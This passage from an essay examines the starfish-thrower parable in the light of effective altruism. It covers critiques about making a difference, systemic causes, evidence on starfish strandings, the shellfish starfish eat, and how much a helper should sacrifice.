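A better question for Jacinta is how much her acting would improve the outcome compared with doing nothing. By that measure, the woman who fetches helpers makes a difference of 2,000 starfish. But Greaves and colleagues think that wanting to make a large difference can be odd even in this sense. Jon hears of a landslide and goes to help. If it is severe, he will save 6 people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save 2 and 1 will die. If he wants to make a larger difference, he has a reason to hope the landslide is severe. That hope seems to be about his own importance, though it does no harm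 because he can't control the landslide.

The wish to have achieved something oneself can do harm when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project certainly saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, equal to, say, a tenth of a life. The risky project has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and if both men choose it, exactly one of them succeeds. Someone with this wish may well choose the safe project. If both men do, they save four lives and cause harm equal to a fifth of a life. If both chose the risky project, they would certainly save four lives and cause no harm, although one of them would save nobody.

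Greaves and colleagues criticise the person who avoids risk to be sure that her own effort counts, and who thinks of this as simply trying to do good. They don't say that wanting to make a difference is wrong. A person who tries to maximise the difference she can expect to make to the outcome will take the risk, and so avoid Rio and Renzo's mistake. Greaves and colleagues also admit that their argument from such joint failures is not conclusive.

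Such a person might answer that she wants a meaningful life, and that a sacrifice that turns out to help nobody would not give her one. Greaves and colleagues find this understandable, but they reply that if helping others is supposed to make her life meaningful, it is strange to think that a choice that helps them less would make it more meaningful.

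## What does the story leave out?

Fetching helpers would save more of the starfish on the beach, but the sea could strand just as many next month. For this reason Zoe Weil, president of the Institute for Humane Education, says in *Humanitarianism Not Enough* that the world needs a different parable. She wants people to become "solutionaries", her word for those who find the cause of a problem and change it so that the problem doesn't come back. On the beach, solutionaries would throw back as many starfish as they could and also ask what had stranded them.

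Weil's example from ordinary charity is a group of volunteers who take unwanted restaurant food to food pantries. Most people in her workshops give this the lowest rating on her scale because it does nothing about the causes of hunger or waste. A pantry volunteer told Weil that her pantry had to throw food away because donors brought more than it could hand out. Weil still calls such work good and says people must never give it up altogether, but she wants them to spend a larger share of their time on the causes of such problems.

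### Why the starfish are on the beach

Erik Assadourian, who directs the Gaian Way, an ecological and spiritual organisation, is harder on the thrower. In *The Parable of the Humane Philanthropist* (Resilience, 2023), he compares the parable with a 1918 story by Kahlil Gibran, in which a man and his soul see someone tenderly putting dead fish back into the sea. The soul calls this person "the humane philanthropist". Assadourian thinks that most donors see themselves as star throwers but are more like Gibran's man. He argues that when animals wash up in large numbers, something has probably gone wrong with the sea, and those thrown back will die there or wash up again. He wants donors to put almost all their time and money into healing the ocean, for example by paying for a lawsuit against a new plastics plant.

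Assadourian's comparison with dead fish is unfair to some of the charity he has in mind, such as meals for homeless people. Unlike a dead fish, which gains nothing, someone who eats one of these meals is less hungry that day, even if she is hungry again the next. Assadourian also admits that changing a whole culture is slow and perhaps impossible by now, which is a reason not to spend nearly everything on it.

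While Weil and Assadourian accuse the thrower of ignoring the cause, Keith Morton, a professor of public and community service at Providence College, accuses the storytellers of choosing a problem whose cause nobody needs to argue about. In a 1999 essay, he asks people to stop telling the story, partly because a storm is nobody's fault. He calls natural disaster "the one circumstance in which charity can be an unmitigated good". A story about such a case suggests that every problem has one right response, free of politics.

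Morton is closer to the truth about starfish. Hewson and colleagues (2019), in *Something Old, Something New?*, reviewed what kills starfish and named storms and currents as causes of mass strandings. Their supplementary table of mass strandings reported by the popular press lists 37 cases from March 2008 to March 2018. In 33 of them, the likely cause includes storms, wind, rough seas or cold. One is attributed to an earthquake, and one has no known cause. The other two involve "starballing", in which starfish curl up their arms and roll along the seabed with the tide. Sheehan and Cousens (2017), in *Starballing*, suggested that this behaviour might explain how so many come ashore together. The table doesn't list pollution as a cause in any of the 37.

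The table is rough evidence because Hewson's team built it from a single Google search and relied on news reports. It implies nearly four strandings a year worldwide, which is surely too few. Labroots' *What's with all the dead starfish?* quotes a curator at London's Natural History Museum, who says that strandings happen every year to some degree but very large ones are unusual.

Strandings may be becoming more common. Only eight of the 37 cases date from before 2014, though the spread of online news could explain that. The Conversation's *Underwater videos could help explain why thousands of starfish are stranded* also describes a rise in reports, and it calls for research into whether climate change is responsible. Schultz (2016) reviewed die-offs among starfish and their relatives and found that they had not become more frequent or extensive since 1897, but die-offs include deaths from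 disease, so this doesn't settle whether strandings have increased. Wales suspects that stronger storms are stranding more starfish. If so, the parable is accidentally an environmental story. He thinks it works less well as one, because throwing starfish back treats only a symptom.

Weil makes an exception for starfish beached by a storm, which seems to cover most real strandings. Dead animals, like Assadourian's dead fish, are also common on real beaches. At Southsea in England, many of the starfish had died before people could help them, according to Hampshire & Isle of Wight Wildlife Trust's *Stranded starfish at Southsea*. But after thousands came ashore at Kirkcaldy in Scotland, the biologist David Ferrier told RTÉ, in *Thousands of starfish in mass stranding at Scottish beach*, that live ones are worth putting back and may well recover. They last only minutes if they are completely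 out of the water. A thrower can identify the live ones by the hundreds of tiny tube feet moving slowly on their undersides.

### Charity and systemic change

Poverty, unlike a storm, has political causes, and critics of effective altruism often say that the movement neglects them. Syme (2019), in *Charity vs. revolution*, develops this objection without using the starfish story. He argues that effective altruists pay too little attention to the systemic causes of poverty and underestimate how much individuals can help change the institutions that keep people poor. He goes further than Weil, because he thinks charity may not be worth doing at all, even for someone who cares only about helping others. He thinks that working to change these institutions may require a person to keep some money for strategic reasons, and to refuse to become rich or to support charity in its present form.

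Effective altruists can answer that their aim doesn't favour charity over politics. At the estimate of about $5,000 per life mentioned earlier, $1 million given to an effective charity saves about 200 lives. Suppose a political campaign costs the same and has a one-in-1,000 chance of winning a reform that would save a million lives. Its expected benefit is 1,000 lives, so an effective altruist should fund it. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected benefit falls to 100 lives, and the charity is better. The campaign's numbers are invented, and in real cases nobody can measure the chance well. So people who all want to do the most good can still disagree about what to fund, and Syme accuses effective altruists of being too pessimistic about politics.

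Broi's criticism in *Effective altruism and systemic change* (2019) is harder to answer, because he accepts the movement's core principles and questions two of its working assumptions. One is that each further dollar given to a cause does less good than the one before. The other is that donors should start with the "low-hanging fruit", the easiest opportunities.

Systemic change may not fit the first assumption. Suppose dredging, rather than a storm, is stranding the starfish, and the town council will ban it if 100 people come to a meeting. If only 50 are going, one more makes no difference, so a woman who considers only what her own hour will add should stay on the beach and throw. If everyone reasons like this, the dredging continues, although 100 people acting together could have ended it. They need to decide as a group, because they will miss the best option if each person compares the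 options alone.

Broi's *Summary of my academic paper "Effective Altruism and Systemic Change"* also mentions the view that easy improvements can undermine more fundamental ones. If volunteers clear the beach every morning, the council may feel less need to act. Someone at one of Weil's talks was similarly concerned that the food pantries might let restaurants stop worrying about waste and other people stop worrying about poverty. Both are reasonable guesses, but neither comes with evidence.

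Some effective altruists seem to agree that the movement has a weakness here. "Politics is an EA blindspot" was among the top ten posts in *Your most valuable posts of 2025*, a list chosen by users of the Effective Altruism Forum.

### People have opinions

A starfish can't object to the way someone helps it. Morton points out that starfish are passive, silent and seem much alike, whereas people who receive help have histories, opinions and differing amounts of power. The story also leaves out the awkward question of who deserves help, since a starfish can't be to blame for being stranded. Morton tells people who want to help to talk, listen and build relationships before they act.

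Wales notes that starfish may end up on the beach because they rolled themselves into a ball to ride the current. He asks whether it is different to save a creature that is responsible for its own predicament, and says he doesn't know. The thrower has a good answer, which is that being rescued matters just as much to someone who is partly to blame for their trouble. It is hard to believe that a thrower should find out how each starfish got there before picking it up.

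Morton's point about opinions is harder to answer. The thrower speaks for the starfish when she says, "It made a difference to that one." She can safely assume that drying out is bad for a starfish. A donor can be much less sure that a village wants a new school more than a well, but can ask the villagers. Effective altruists have their own reason to ask, because a gift that people don't value will usually do them less good.

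That reason treats people's opinions as evidence about what will benefit them. Morton also wants helpers to work alongside others and learn from them how to act. A donor who sends money to another continent can pay for a survey of what people there want, but she can hardly have that kind of relationship with them. But if the money prevents a child's death from malaria, the missing relationship seems a small loss. There may also be no time to form one in an emergency, such as when a starfish will last only minutes out of the water or a toddler is drowning in Singer's pond.

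### What the starfish eat

Morton also objects that the thrower may be interfering with nature, since birds might go hungry if someone throws their food back into the sea. Hewson and colleagues note that gulls eat starfish, though relatively few other animals do. In National Geographic's *Is Unbeaching Starfish Sustainable?*, Tim Clabon, a volunteer marine conservation officer, says that throwing starfish back "would have no effect on the natural balance".

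Geoffrey Miller, the evolutionary psychologist who raised the problem of shellfish under Wales's story, was counting individual animals, so Clabon's assurance about nature as a whole doesn't address his objection. His figure of 9,000 assumes that a starfish eats five shellfish a day and is rescued halfway through a ten-year life, which leaves it time to eat 9,125 more.

These inputs are guesses. Miller says that a starfish may eat two to eight shellfish a day and live for 5 to 30 years. After its rescue, it would eat about 1,800 shellfish using the lowest figures and about 44,000 using the highest. Another reader quoted a typical rate of half a mussel a day, which would reduce Miller's 9,000 to about 900.

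The calculation also assumes that the starfish survives and that the shellfish would otherwise have escaped a painful death. Many might have died anyway, some of them eaten by another starfish. Starfish can do great damage to shellfish. *Research Progress on Starfish Outbreaks and Their Prevention and Utilization* describes a bay in China where they reached 300 per square metre in 2007 and nearly wiped out the young clams and abalone. But losing starfish affects other animals too, so a full count would have to include more than the shellfish. After disease killed large numbers of sunflower stars off British Columbia from 2013, Schultz found knock-on effects on sea urchins and kelp.

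The reader who answered that mussels and clams have no brain, only clusters of nerve cells, also said that simple mechanisms could explain their reactions to injury. He thought that shellfish either can suffer or can't, with only a tiny probability that they can, so it was a mistake to imagine each one suffering faintly. Such a low probability greatly reduces the expected harm but doesn't eliminate it. At 1%, saving one starfish still leads to about 90 painful deaths in expectation, using Miller's figure. Miller added that if shellfish feel anything, they probably feel the struggle to keep their shells closed against a starfish, because evolution has strongly favored resisting.

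Starfish, like mussels, have no brain. If that makes it unlikely that a mussel suffers when a starfish eats it, it also makes it unlikely that a starfish suffers on the sand, in which case the rescue may not matter to the starfish. The point about brains also doesn't cover everything starfish eat. Wales notes that they eat barnacles, which are crustaceans with proper nervous systems.

Even if Miller is right about the shellfish, it doesn't follow that people should leave starfish to die. Another reader of Wales's story remarked that it would be surprising if this were the best way to help shellfish. None of this matters to someone who takes the starfish to stand for people. Wales knew most of these facts when he wrote his story and left them out because they would have distracted from its point, but part of him thinks the story is worse for being so simple.

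### When to stop throwing

In Wales's version, the man raises the objection, a little girl answers, "It mattered to that one," and he snorts and walks away. The girl keeps throwing for hours. The rough starfish and the broken shells in the sand make her fingers bleed and scrape some of the skin off her palm. Another man gives her water and tells her to stop, but doesn't help. She repeats her reply under her breath until she is hoarse.

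The girl's mother finds her after midnight. The girl says that the starfish will die without her, and that she doesn't want to be the sort of person who leaves them to die. Her mother answers that she has to be that sort of person to survive, and that if she collapses on the beach, she will need rescuing too. She tells the girl to "save as many as you can, but take breaks, get good sleep, eat well," and then to go back and save more. The girl notices old scars and calluses on her mother's hands, and cries as they walk home.

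The story appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021 or later, since Miller mentions a film from that year in the comments. Readers voted it up to a score of 169, and one called the story and Miller's comment together "a really beautiful encapsulation" of effective altruism. Most of the discussion was about shellfish and ecosystems, and hardly any of it was about how much the girl should give up.

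The thrower's reply justifies her first throw but gives her no reason to stop, because the next starfish matters as much as the last. This raises what philosophers call the demandingness objection, the complaint that a moral view asks too much of people. The objection applies to donors too, because if a few thousand dollars can save a child, the next few thousand can probably save another.

Without denying that every starfish matters, her mother argues mainly that the girl will save more of them if she rests. Suppose the girl can throw 100 an hour. If she throws for 15 hours and then can't lift her arm for the rest of the week, she saves 1,500. If she throws for five hours a day all week, she saves 3,500. But this works only if there are still live starfish on the beach the next day. After a single storm there may be none, and then more starfish die for every hour she rests. The mother's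 advice suits problems that last for years, such as poverty. The scars on the girl's hands suggest that strandings are also a lasting problem for her.

Even then, the argument permits only as much rest as makes the girl better at throwing. If she could save more starfish by giving up her friends and schooling, it would require her to do so. To set a lower limit, her mother would have to say that the girl's own life matters too, and that she may sometimes put it first even when more starfish will die. Counting lives won't establish this, since there is one girl and there are thousands of starfish. Chappell's view that people can act admirably without doing the most good they can would allow her to go home before her hands bled.

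Other people could also have made the girl's choice easier. The man who brought water and the man who snorted could each have thrown starfish for an hour instead. So much is demanded of her partly because neither of them did. Some people would say she need do only her fair share, however little the others do. But the starfish the two men could have saved are still on the sand, and she can reach some of them.
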